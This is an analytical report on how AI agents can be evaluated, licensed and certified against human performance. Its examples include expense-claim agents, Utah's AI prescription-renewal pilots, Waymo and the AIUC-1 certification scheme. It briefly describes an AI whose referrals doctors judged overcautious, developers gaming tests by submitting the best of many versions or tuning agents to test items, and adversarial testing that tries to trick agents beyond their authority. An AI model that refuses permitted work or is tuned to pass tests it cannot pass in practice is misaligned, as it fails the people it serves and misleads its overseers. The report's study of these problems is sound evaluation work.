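Public benchmarks are much smaller. If the agent and the people each had a 4% error rate, the smallest workable margin would be about 4.1 points on OSWorld's 361 tasks and about 7.5 points on the 108 workflows in OSWorld 2.0. Agents' actual success rates on OSWorld 2.0 are closer to 50%, where results vary most, so the margin would have to be wider. If an agent and a group of people each completed 42% of the workflows, it would be about 19 points.

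Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve this. *Stateful CARS* (2026) reports six sets of paired runs on the same 15 customer service tasks, each tested for non-inferiority with a margin of 10 points. Four of the six sets failed because their confidence intervals were too wide. Two sets with the same model configuration gave differences of 13.3 points in opposite directions. The researchers treated the 90 paired runs as 15 independent tasks and concluded that they would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks, or 150 to 1,500.

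### The claims tested and the claims to come

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains why new claims are more useful than repeats. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider class of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions happened to be in the set. According to *New Report*, NIST's page announcing the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

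Suppose an agent always gets 3% of a firm's claims wrong and has a 1% chance of an error on each of the others, for a total error rate of about 4%. If the firm tests 150 claims ten times each, it learns the error rate on those 150 to within about half a percentage point. But its estimate for all such claims could be off by about 2.7 points, because the sample may contain too many or too few of the claims that the agent always gets wrong. Testing 1,500 different claims once each takes the same number of runs and reduces that uncertainty to about 1 point. Repeating some claims is still useful for measuring reliability.

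Keller and colleagues also propose a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. It gives narrower confidence intervals but relies on more assumptions. No statistical model can extend the result to claims unlike any in the sample, such as those from a country where the firm has just opened an office.

In January 2026, NIST also issued draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which it acknowledges that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends evaluators record what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether a benchmark measures their target directly or is only a proxy. For this firm, OSWorld is a proxy. Automated benchmarks work best on structured, stable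 tasks with verifiable answers, and less well when the work changes or involves people. Expense claims have checkable totals, but they involve employees who answer questions and send new receipts.

Researchers at Princeton University commented on the draft, asking NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective. A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to what the firm needs. It describes a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own goals.

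### When the agent can hand claims to a person

Testing an agent that can pass difficult claims to a clerk requires measuring at least the share of claims it handles and its error rate on them. The agent can lower its error rate by handling only easy claims, so that rate should be compared with the clerks' error rate on the same claims. Suppose the agent handles 70% of claims and gets 2% of those wrong, while clerks get 4% of all claims wrong. If clerks get only 1% wrong among the claims the agent handles and 11% wrong among the rest, the agent makes twice as many errors as they would on the claims it handles, even though its error rate is half their overall rate.

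A fair test compares the present staff with the whole new arrangement, including the clerks who handle the claims the agent hands over. Here the agent's errors affect 1.4% of all claims (0.7 × 2%) and the clerks' errors affect 3.3% (0.3 × 11%), or 4.7% in total. That is worse than the present staff's 4%, but the new arrangement might be acceptable if it saves enough money.

Suppose a clerk costs $10 per claim and the agent costs $4, including on claims it hands over. The new arrangement costs $7 per claim on average. If a clerk also spends $2 worth of time reviewing each claim the agent accepts, the average rises to $8.40. A reviewer who catches 80% of the agent's errors and adds none would reduce the total error rate to about 3.6%, compared with 4% for the present staff. If the reviewer caught only half, the rate would be 4%.

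#### How well people catch agents' mistakes

A large experiment at Alibaba suggests that handing an agent's work to a person helps only in some cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Workers in one group supervised an agent on standard enquiries and handled other chats themselves, while the control group handled all chats themselves. Workers supervising the agent could take over a chat at any time, and software alerted them to chats that seemed likely to fail.

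The agent shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but ratings for the chats it was eligible to handle fell substantially. Human workers kept up the quality of service when the software handed over a technical problem that was beyond the agent. They did less well when it handed over a chat because the customer was already upset, sending fewer messages and doing less to look for information and offer solutions, though taking over earlier helped.

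The agent is more than two years old, and only 17% of chats received a rating. Pay may also have contributed, since Alibaba paid for these chats by volume, apparently without the quality bonus that applied to others. Expense claims also involve fewer angry customers. Still, a clerk who takes over after 400 steps may receive a half-finished report with errors, so an expense agent should hand over as soon as it finds conflicting receipts. Supervisors in the experiment also gave more attention to the chats they handled themselves, a benefit that a trial of the agent's claims alone would miss.

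Adding a person does not always improve on the agent alone. In the clinical data that *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) examines, clinicians with AI help did better than clinicians alone, but not better than the model alone. The clinicians in these studies were reading matched cases, so the result may not carry over to working clinics or expense offices. But it shows why a firm should compare the clerk alone, the agent alone, and the two together. Once clerks and the agent are working together, the firm can have a clerk and the agent each redo a random sample of claims alone.

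Neither study measured how many wrong payments the firm's own reviewers would catch. The firm can estimate this by planting known errors in copies of claims and counting how many the reviewers notice. If they catch 80 of 100, the true catch rate for similar errors is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, because a plausible wrong allowance is harder to spot than a missing total.

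### From silent running to full use

An agent that passes a test on past claims can next run silently alongside the clerks. It works on copies of incoming claims in a copy of the portal, while the clerks handle the originals without seeing its answers. This tests the agent on new cases without risking real payments. But the agent can't write to employees, because they would then get questions from both it and the clerks, so a silent run shows little about how it deals with people.

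In a limited release, the agent files a random tenth of low-value claims and a clerk approves each payment. Random selection keeps the comparison with staff fair. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and people were available to correct them.

Monitoring has to continue after full release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, explain that tests before release usually take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. They divide monitoring into six categories:

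- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays available and consistent
- human factors: whether the system is clear to the people who use it and serves them well
- security: whether it resists attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it benefits people more widely

Rao and colleagues do not specify how often to monitor, but the firm can calculate how likely a given number of checks is to detect a rise in errors. Suppose the agent's normal error rate is 4%, and the firm checks 1,000 random claims a month and investigates if more than 5.2% are wrong. It then has about an 85% chance of noticing a rise to 6% within a month, but only a 38% chance of noticing a rise to 5%.

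A new model version or a redesigned portal calls for another test, which can be much smaller than the original trial if the old and new versions tend to fail on the same claims. If each gets 4% wrong and three-quarters of those errors coincide, about 390 claims are enough for a 2-point margin. The firm should compare each new version with the one that passed the original trial. If it compared each version only with the one before it, five updates could each add a point of error and pass, leaving the agent five points worse. The firm should also withhold some test claims from whoever adjusts the agent's instructions, because they may otherwise end up tuning the agent to the test.

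### Cost, privacy and new kinds of claim

Such a trial would cost about $36,000. Having the clerks and the agent each process 1,500 claims would cost $21,000, at $10 per claim for the clerks and $4 for the agent, and grading all 3,000 results at $5 each would add $15,000. If the new arrangement saves $1.60 per claim, a firm with 10,000 claims a month would recover the total in a little over two months. The firm could avoid most of the cost of the clerks' work by grading their original work on past claims, provided its records include the first version of each report, before anyone corrected it.

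A firm with 200 claims a month has more reason not to run a full trial. It could accept a 5-point margin, which needs only about 240 claims in each group, and still have a clerk approve every payment. It could also pool claims with similar firms, though the result would cover their staff as well as its own.

Privacy is harder to deal with. Expense claims contain names, addresses, bank details and sometimes medical bills. Removing these can spoil the test, because the agent may need to check that the name on a receipt matches the employee's. Replacing each name with the same false name throughout can preserve such checks, but the process rarely catches everything. Tannenbaum reports that 0.16% of an audited sample of sales conversations still contained personal information after automatic removal and manual checks. At that rate, two or three of 1,500 claims would still contain some. The firm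 would have to solve much of this problem anyway before letting the agent handle live claims, so it can run the trial under the same protections.

Outside testing may help with both cost and leaked answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme NIST announced in July 2026. Researchers and other experts can contribute datasets, which NIST keeps from model developers and uses to test leading models. A group of firms could contribute disguised expense claims and share the results. Each firm would still have to test its own clerks, harnesses and review procedures.

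The last objection is that past claims cannot include problems that have not happened yet. Silent running helps, and the firm can also invent variations, such as changing a currency, rearranging an airline's receipt or having a correction arrive halfway through a claim. Roig used a similar method to build 570 test items from 19 templates, changing the questions and the data so that a model could not rely on remembered answers. These variations cover only problems that somebody anticipated. For the rest, the firm depends on the agent to hand over unfamiliar claims, and on payment limits when it fails to.

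## Licensing: permission to do a regulated job

If a trial shows that an agent files expense claims as well as the clerks do, the firm can deploy it straight away, because no law reserves that work for licensed people. But prescribing medicines, driving on public roads and arguing most cases in court require a licence, which is legal permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids. Somebody must hold that licence, however confident the employer is in the agent.

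A licence is different from product approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a CT scanner, and a state board licenses the doctor who reads the scans. The scanner has a fixed purpose, so its maker can test it against a list of requirements. The doctor faces cases that nobody listed in advance, so the board looks for evidence of training and judgement, and can discipline the doctor for seriously bad judgement. An AI agent is hard to classify because it is a product that a company sells, but people want it for work that calls for judgement.

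### What a professional licence consists of

Most professional licences require an exam, and a good exam is based on a study of the job. The organisation that runs the American nursing exam regularly surveys newly licensed nurses about how often they do particular activities and how much each one matters to patients, then uses the answers to decide how many questions each subject gets. OSWorld is not based on such a study, because it was designed to test agents on ordinary software, not to represent an occupation.

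Experts then set the pass mark, often by a method named after the American psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just competent enough to practise, and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the judges' average estimates:

pass mark = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

where p₁ is the average estimate for question 1, and so on for n questions. If three judges put the chance on one question at 60%, 70% and 80%, that question adds 0.7 to the pass mark. If the averages for a 200-question paper add up to 136, candidates need 136 marks, or 68%. In many versions, the judges see how real candidates did and can revise their estimates.

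An Angoff pass mark is a judgement about how well somebody has to do before the public should trust them, whereas a human baseline such as the 72.36% on OSWorld measures how well some students did. A pass mark can be well below the average score of people in the profession, or above the average of everyone who sits the exam.

The method would be hard to apply to agents. Examiners can guess what a borderline human candidate would get wrong because they have met many of them, but a borderline agent might write a flawless script and then fail to close a drifting window. A total score also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which is dangerous if the weakness could hurt somebody. The British driving test deals with this by counting faults separately by seriousness. A candidate can pass with 15 minor faults but fails for a single serious or dangerous one.

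The exam is only one part of getting and keeping a licence. American doctors must also complete at least a year of supervised hospital training, and more in some states. Once licensed, they must follow rules such as those on consent, record-keeping and confidentiality. If they break them, the board can fine them, restrict what they do or revoke their licences. The exam therefore does not need to cover everything that could go wrong, because supervisors and the board can catch some of it.

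### Whether licensing exams predict good work

There is reasonable evidence that scores on medical exams predict how patients fare. John Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania under 2,525 doctors who had trained abroad. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and hospitals, they found that a score one standard deviation higher on the clinical knowledge part of the US licensing exam was associated with about 4% lower mortality. If 5% of patients would otherwise have died, that is one fewer death per 500 patients.

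Exams can also predict conduct. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who had taken a Canadian clinical skills exam, in which candidates examine and talk to actors playing patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had about 38% more complaints made about them to regulators.

All these doctors had passed, so neither study shows what would have happened if the people who failed had been allowed to practise. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) came closer to testing that. Until the 1980s, four American states let graduates of local law schools practise without taking the bar exam. For the first ten years of their careers, lawyers who had skipped the exam were publicly disciplined about as often as those who had passed it, though modest differences appeared later. Public discipline is a crude measure of a lawyer's work,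 and law school had already excluded many of the people who might have failed. Still, the result suggests that an exam can be a decent measure of skill and yet add little protection on top of years of training.

An agent has not been through law school or a hospital residency, so an exam would have to provide more of the evidence that it is competent. Separate evidence would also be needed that agents' scores predict how well they do the job. A correlation between doctors' scores and their patients' outcomes cannot be assumed to hold for models, for the same reasons that exam results are less informative about models than about people.

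### Driving: the careful and competent driver

Driving law has gone furthest in holding machines to a human standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether to allow a self-driving vehicle on public roads. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the principles must ensure that these vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already use this standard to judge whether a person has driven badly.

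A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose, for illustration, that reckless drivers cover 5% of miles and crash ten times as often per mile as careful ones. If careful drivers have a crash rate of 1, the average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45. A vehicle that crashes 20% less often than average would have a rate of 1.16, which is still 16% worse than a careful driver. A company that reports beating "human drivers" may well have beaten an easier standard than the one in the Act.

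The standard also covers conduct as well as crash rates. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* counts ten draft principles, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, groups them into five themes:

- control of the vehicle
- noticing and reacting to hazards
- obeying traffic rules
- dealing with other road users
- adapting to road conditions

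A vehicle could crash very rarely and still fall short on one of these, for example by ignoring a police officer's signals.

Britain is still implementing the Act. The government consulted on the draft principles from June to September 2026 and plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents, reports that the full system is expected in late 2027 and will include a yearly review of each fleet's performance. An earlier law, from 2018, let ministers list vehicles as automated, but they had listed none by June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). China has a similar timetable. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that from July 2027 manufacturers there will have to show that automated systems are as safe as human drivers.

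#### Waymo's average and California's ban

American states have let driverless cars onto the road without waiting for a national standard of this kind, so there is already a long record. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). This is the company's own analysis, but the gap is large. In the invented example above, a vehicle with 82% fewer crashes than average would have a crash rate of 0.26, far below the careful driver's 1.

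On 11 November 2026 California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

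The 82% and the ban are compatible because the 82% is an average over all of Waymo's driving, while the ban concerns one part of it. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets. Freeway closures are rare, and a car that handles them badly could go millions of miles before meeting one. When it does, people may be working on the road and traffic may be approaching at high speed. All the cars run the same software, so if several make the same mistake, that suggests a shared fault rather than bad luck.

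Waymo's record is also too short to draw firm conclusions about deaths. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect human drivers to have about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even if Waymo had no deaths, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the national rate.

A good argument against the ban is that people who cannot take a Waymo on the freeway will mostly ride with a human driver. If Waymo's freeway crash rate is also 82% lower, the ban will cause more injuries than it prevents. A regulator who cared only about total injuries would want to see that rate before acting. But California withdrew permission only for the part of the job where the cars had gone wrong, which is easier to justify while the company looks for the fault.

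### Medicine: prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. Doctronic charges patients $4. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

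A patient proves who they are and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system looks up the prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. It approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days if everything fits the guidelines, and otherwise passes the case to a doctor. It can renew 192 listed medicines, none of them controlled drugs, but cannot start a new one or change a dose.

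Utah has promised not to enforce certain licensing laws against Doctronic for 12 months. Legally, the agreement is not a licence, and it says it is not an endorsement. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect licensed a machine to practise medicine, whatever the arrangement is called. The agreement keeps some parts of a doctor's licence.

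| Part of a doctor's licence | Utah's agreement with Doctronic |
|---|---|
| Exam based on a study of the job | A company study of 500 urgent-care visits |
| Pass mark | Measures named, but no figure to reach |
| Supervised practice | Doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before they go out, the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10% each month |
| Rules of conduct | Listed medicines only, with set reasons for calling in a doctor |
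| Somebody to discipline | The state can end the agreement at any time, but waives discipline of the doctor named as prescriber |

#### The evidence before the launch

In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study that compared its AI with doctors in 500 online urgent-care visits. The treatment plans matched in all but four visits (99.2%). Two of the company's founders helped write the study.

The AI's most likely diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of visits, so in at least 18% of visits they disagreed about what was probably wrong but still had matching plans. That can be sensible, because many minor illnesses call for rest and fluids whatever their cause, but it makes 99.2% agreement on plans a less demanding result than it sounds. Urgent care is also a different job from renewing a heart medicine that somebody has taken for six years. Utah was in much the same position as the firm that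 cites OSWorld for expense claims, except that Utah planned to have every early case checked.

#### The results since

In May, Utah published figures for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered about three in ten of these referrals overcautious.

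Doctronic prefers a higher figure of 97%, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports as the share of renewals approved by at least one of two doctors. The second doctor looked at a case only when the first wanted more information, which favours the AI because approvals were not rechecked. If, for example, a second doctor had also reviewed the approved cases and objected to 6% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the renewals (0.91 × 0.94). The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun its own review.

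Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports newer figures, for January to September, from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. The AI received 2,317 requests and completed fewer than 600. Some of the others presumably ended early, for instance because the medicine was not on the list. In 13 renewals, two doctors both disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. That would be about 0.6% of all requests but more than 2% of those the AI completed. The second figure is closer to what a patient would want to know. Doctronic says that nobody has come to harm, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the spring, records no serious incidents. Even if none of the completed renewals caused serious harm, there are too few of them to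 rule out a rate of 1 in 200 by the rule of three.

Utah's second agreement was stricter. It lets a company called Legion renew psychiatric medicines, and the Utah Department of Commerce says that doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short of this, although Doctronic's list of medicines is much broader.

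Legion's pass marks also show why the later stage matters. The first stage allows four disagreements in 250, so a system whose true agreement rate was 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing. It would almost certainly fail the second stage, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000, but by then the medicines would already have gone out.

#### What agreement leaves out

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the launch and argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without being assessed could spend years on the wrong treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

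The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone cannot show that the system is safe. If a doctor sees only what the AI has collected, both can make the same mistake. Doctronic's list includes the thyroid medicine levothyroxine, which doctors need blood tests to use safely. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can access a patient's test results. They wrote that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

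The state's best reply is that doctors often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient or the full record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether Doctronic should need access to health records, starts from the information that prescribers across the country usually have. That is fair, because the right human baseline is how doctors actually renew prescriptions. But using that baseline requires measuring how often doctors' ordinary renewals are wrong, and agreement rates do not show that either.

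Utah approved three more health AI pilots in October. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. One pilot covers first prescriptions for acne, but doctors must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

### Licensing clinical AI as a practitioner

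In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Bressman, who does not object to AI prescribing as such, argues that the FDA's rules for medical software suit programs with one narrow use, such as reading a particular kind of scan. A general model can interpret blood tests, adjust doses and counsel patients, which makes it more like a doctor than a device such as a pacemaker. Bressman would therefore have AI systems meet common entry standards and then stay under supervision, as doctors do.

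Under this proposal, passing a written medical exam would count for little, because models can do very well on exam questions and still invent facts, flatter the patient or give a different answer the next day. Developers would have to measure those faults before release. Bressman also wants one national body in charge. Companies now choose their own measures and persuade a state to accept them. Bressman compares this to American medicine in the nineteenth century, before medical schools had common standards.

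Federal law on AI prescribing is unsettled. Bressman believes that Doctronic's system meets the FDA's definition of a medical device, while Utah and the company treat prescribing as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system prescribe if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill had not left committee by April 2026. Some states are restricting AI instead. Illinois, for example, banned AI from providing therapy in 2025 and reserved that work for licensed professionals.

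#### Microsoft's diagnostic study

The most impressive evidence for clinical AI comes from a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the doctors. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

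The doctors had reference materials, which makes the comparison fairer than in an early version of the study from 2025, where doctors worked without references or colleagues and scored about 20%. Some of the improvement probably came from being able to look things up, though other things may also have changed between the two versions.

However, the hard cases are diagnostic puzzles that a generalist would normally send to a specialist. The doctors who scored 36% may be good at their jobs, because a large part of a generalist's job is recognising when to refer. The 47% on emergency cases is harder to discount. Simulated patients also do not play down symptoms or forget to mention another medicine they take. The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO is better than these doctors at diagnosing from a case file. A licensing board would still need to know how it treats real patients and how often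 its wrong answers are dangerous.

### Whether to license agents

In its published conditions for Doctronic and Legion, Utah measures agreement with doctors on real requests. Britain's draft driving principles concern behaviour on the road. Neither relies on a computer-use benchmark. A regulator deciding about prescriptions can examine prescriptions directly, so a score for editing spreadsheets on Ubuntu would add very little.

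The case for licensing agents is that a regulator can control them more closely than people. A doctor's licence covers nearly all of medicine, and regulators rely on doctors to avoid work beyond their training, such as brain surgery. A regulator can limit an agent to 192 medicines, and software can enforce the limit. An agent's early stages can also be safer than a junior doctor's training, because a doctor can check every decision before it takes effect and the system records each one. Permission is also easier to withdraw from an agent. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time for any reason, while a doctor facing the loss of a licence is entitled to a hearing and can often appeal.

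An agent's permission is easy to withdraw, but suspending it affects all its users on the same day, whereas suspending a doctor affects only that doctor's patients. A regulator might hesitate to do that once hundreds of thousands of people depend on the service. Partial bans like California's help if the fault is confined to one part of the job.

#### Nobody to hold responsible

When a doctor renews the wrong medicine, the patient can complain to a board about a named person. With Doctronic, Nonalgorithmic explains, responsibility is spread across the developer, a contracted doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. The company carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement leaves patients free to sue. One proposed remedy is to make the AI a legal person.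 Pope Leo XIV objected in October 2026 that this risked obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

The British Act offers a more conventional solution to this problem by requiring a company to take responsibility for how each self-driving vehicle drives. The government can fine that company or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. The person in the driving seat is not to blame for what the car does while it is driving itself. A company cannot feel shame or lose its vocation, and it may treat fines as a cost of doing business, so the threat of these penalties affects it differently than it would a doctor. Utah largely created its own accountability gap when it agreed not to discipline the doctor whose name goes on the prescription.

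#### A licensee that keeps changing

An agent may change much more in the months after a test than a doctor does after passing an exam. After seeing that some of the AI's referrals were overcautious, one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well make the system more useful, but the 91% and 97% would then have been measured on an earlier version. TechTarget quotes the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello on a related danger, "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after it has been accepted and faces less scrutiny than it did at first.

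The obvious remedy, making each new version start again, would be slow. Doctronic received about 257 requests a month from January to September. At that rate, 1,250 supervised cases would take nearly five months, even if every request counted. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a company would have to skip its supplier's new releases and use an outdated model to finish the supervised stages.

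After a small change, regulators could require only a shorter retest on cases that Doctronic's doctors have already judged, much as the expense firm would with old claims. Some new supervised cases would still be necessary, because the old ones contain only the questions that the old version asked.

#### Teaching to the test

Human candidates also study past papers, but they can take the exam itself only a few times. The US medical licensing exam allows four attempts at each stage. A developer can try hundreds of versions of an agent on the same cases and submit the best. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% has a 13% chance of passing Legion's first stage. If a developer tried ten such versions on separate sets of cases, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one passed, although none was good enough.

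Testing is still worthwhile, but this is a reason for regulators to keep their test cases secret, limit the number of attempts, and keep checking after they grant permission. Doctronic's agreement calls for doctors to review 5–10% of renewals every month once the first two stages are over. If the renewals are chosen at random and the reviewers do not work for the company, these checks will be hard to prepare for, because the patients have not yet asked for their renewals.

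## Certification: proof of meeting a standard

Certification is a third party's statement that a product or organisation meets a written standard. It usually gives no legal permission, so a firm can let an agent file expense claims without it. But a firm buying an agent can rarely see how the seller built or tested it, so it may ask for a certificate. Whether the certificate supports the argument for deployment depends on what the standard requires.

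### What a certificate can attest

A certifier could attest to a car maker's processes (it follows a quality-control procedure), the safeguards in its cars (they have anti-lock brakes), or the cars' measured performance (they stop from 100 km/h within 40 metres). A carefully run factory can still make cars that stop too slowly, so evidence about processes does not establish performance.

The main schemes for AI mostly cover processes and safeguards.

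| Scheme | Organisation's processes | Product's safeguards | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | Yes | Only through the organisation's own procedures | No required level |
| SOC 2, accountants' reports on a service company's controls | Yes | General security, not risks specific to agents | No |
| AIUC-1, a private standard for agents | Yes | Yes | Failures in adversarial tests, not success at the job |
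| EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | The provider declares its own accuracy figures |
| Agreed-upon procedures, accountants' checks that the client selects | If selected | If selected | If selected |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses the risks and reviews the results. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the standard concerns the management system, not the agent's behaviour. It requires the organisation to decide what to measure but sets no score to reach. A company whose agent got a third of expense claims wrong could hold the certificate if it measured the errors, recorded them and was working to reduce them. The certificate is still mildly reassuring to a buyer, because a company has to measure its agent's errors before it can report how many there are.

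An agreed-upon procedures report comes closest to certifying performance. *AI Accuracy*, published by Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells such reports, proposes using them to check an AI system's accuracy. The client and the accountant agree on the checks, and the accountant reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. For example, the accountant might recalculate 300 claims that an agent has filed and report that 12 were wrong. This is evidence of performance, but a client who wanted a flattering report could pick claims from an easy month.

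### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is an American startup that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. According to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, the company planned from the start to offer a standard, audits and insurance for agents together. The standard is called AIUC-1.

AIUC attached the text of the July 2026 release to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. It has 51 requirements in force, some of them optional, in six domains:

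- data and privacy (8 requirements), such as keeping one customer's data from reaching another
- security (10), such as resisting attempts to trick the agent and blocking actions beyond its authority
- safety (12), mainly preventing harmful outputs and answers on subjects outside the agent's job
- reliability (4), which covers invented facts and unsafe use of tools
- accountability (15), such as keeping logs, planning for failures and naming who approves changes
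- society (2), which covers help with cyberattacks and with weapons of mass destruction

Six of these requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks particular to the agent, invented facts and tool use.

Outside auditors accredited by AIUC check the company's policies and controls. One of them, Sensiba, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. Another is the British standards company BSI, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer service agents, says the certificate lasts 12 months, provided the tests continue every three months.

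AIUC's submission gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company would have to restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log each call. An outside tester would then try to make the agent act beyond its authority. These checks are useful to a firm worried about wrong payments, and ordinary benchmarks seldom include them.

However, none of the 51 requirements sets a minimum success rate at the agent's job or compares the agent with people. An optional requirement for a quality management system suggests performance targets, but the company chooses them. Another requirement gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that needs approval. A third is that companies limit what they publish about their systems, including performance metrics. This is meant to make attacks harder, but it could also leave buyers with less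 information about how well the agent works.

#### The ElevenLabs certificate

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling, announced in February 2026 that it had insurance based on an AIUC-1 certificate. Its agents had gone through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios modelled on real AI failures. ElevenLabs says the result confirms that the agents are robust enough for companies to use. The announcement does not include the number of tests the agents failed or how often they do what a caller asks.

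One customer used the platform to build an agent that answers questions about properties, and had it certified separately in four weeks. A letting agency considering that agent would learn from the certification that testers had tried hard to make it leak data or invent facts, but not whether it books viewings for the right flat on the right day. An agent that declined every request could do well on many adversarial tests, much as an agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

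Harvey, a legal AI company, gives slightly more detail about its certificate, reporting more than 3,000 tests and no critical failures. By the rule of three, the rate of critical failures in tests like these is probably below 0.1%. But AIUC's list has 86 risk categories, so if the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 35, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 8%. These are also failure rates under attack, which can't be converted into failure rates in ordinary legal work.

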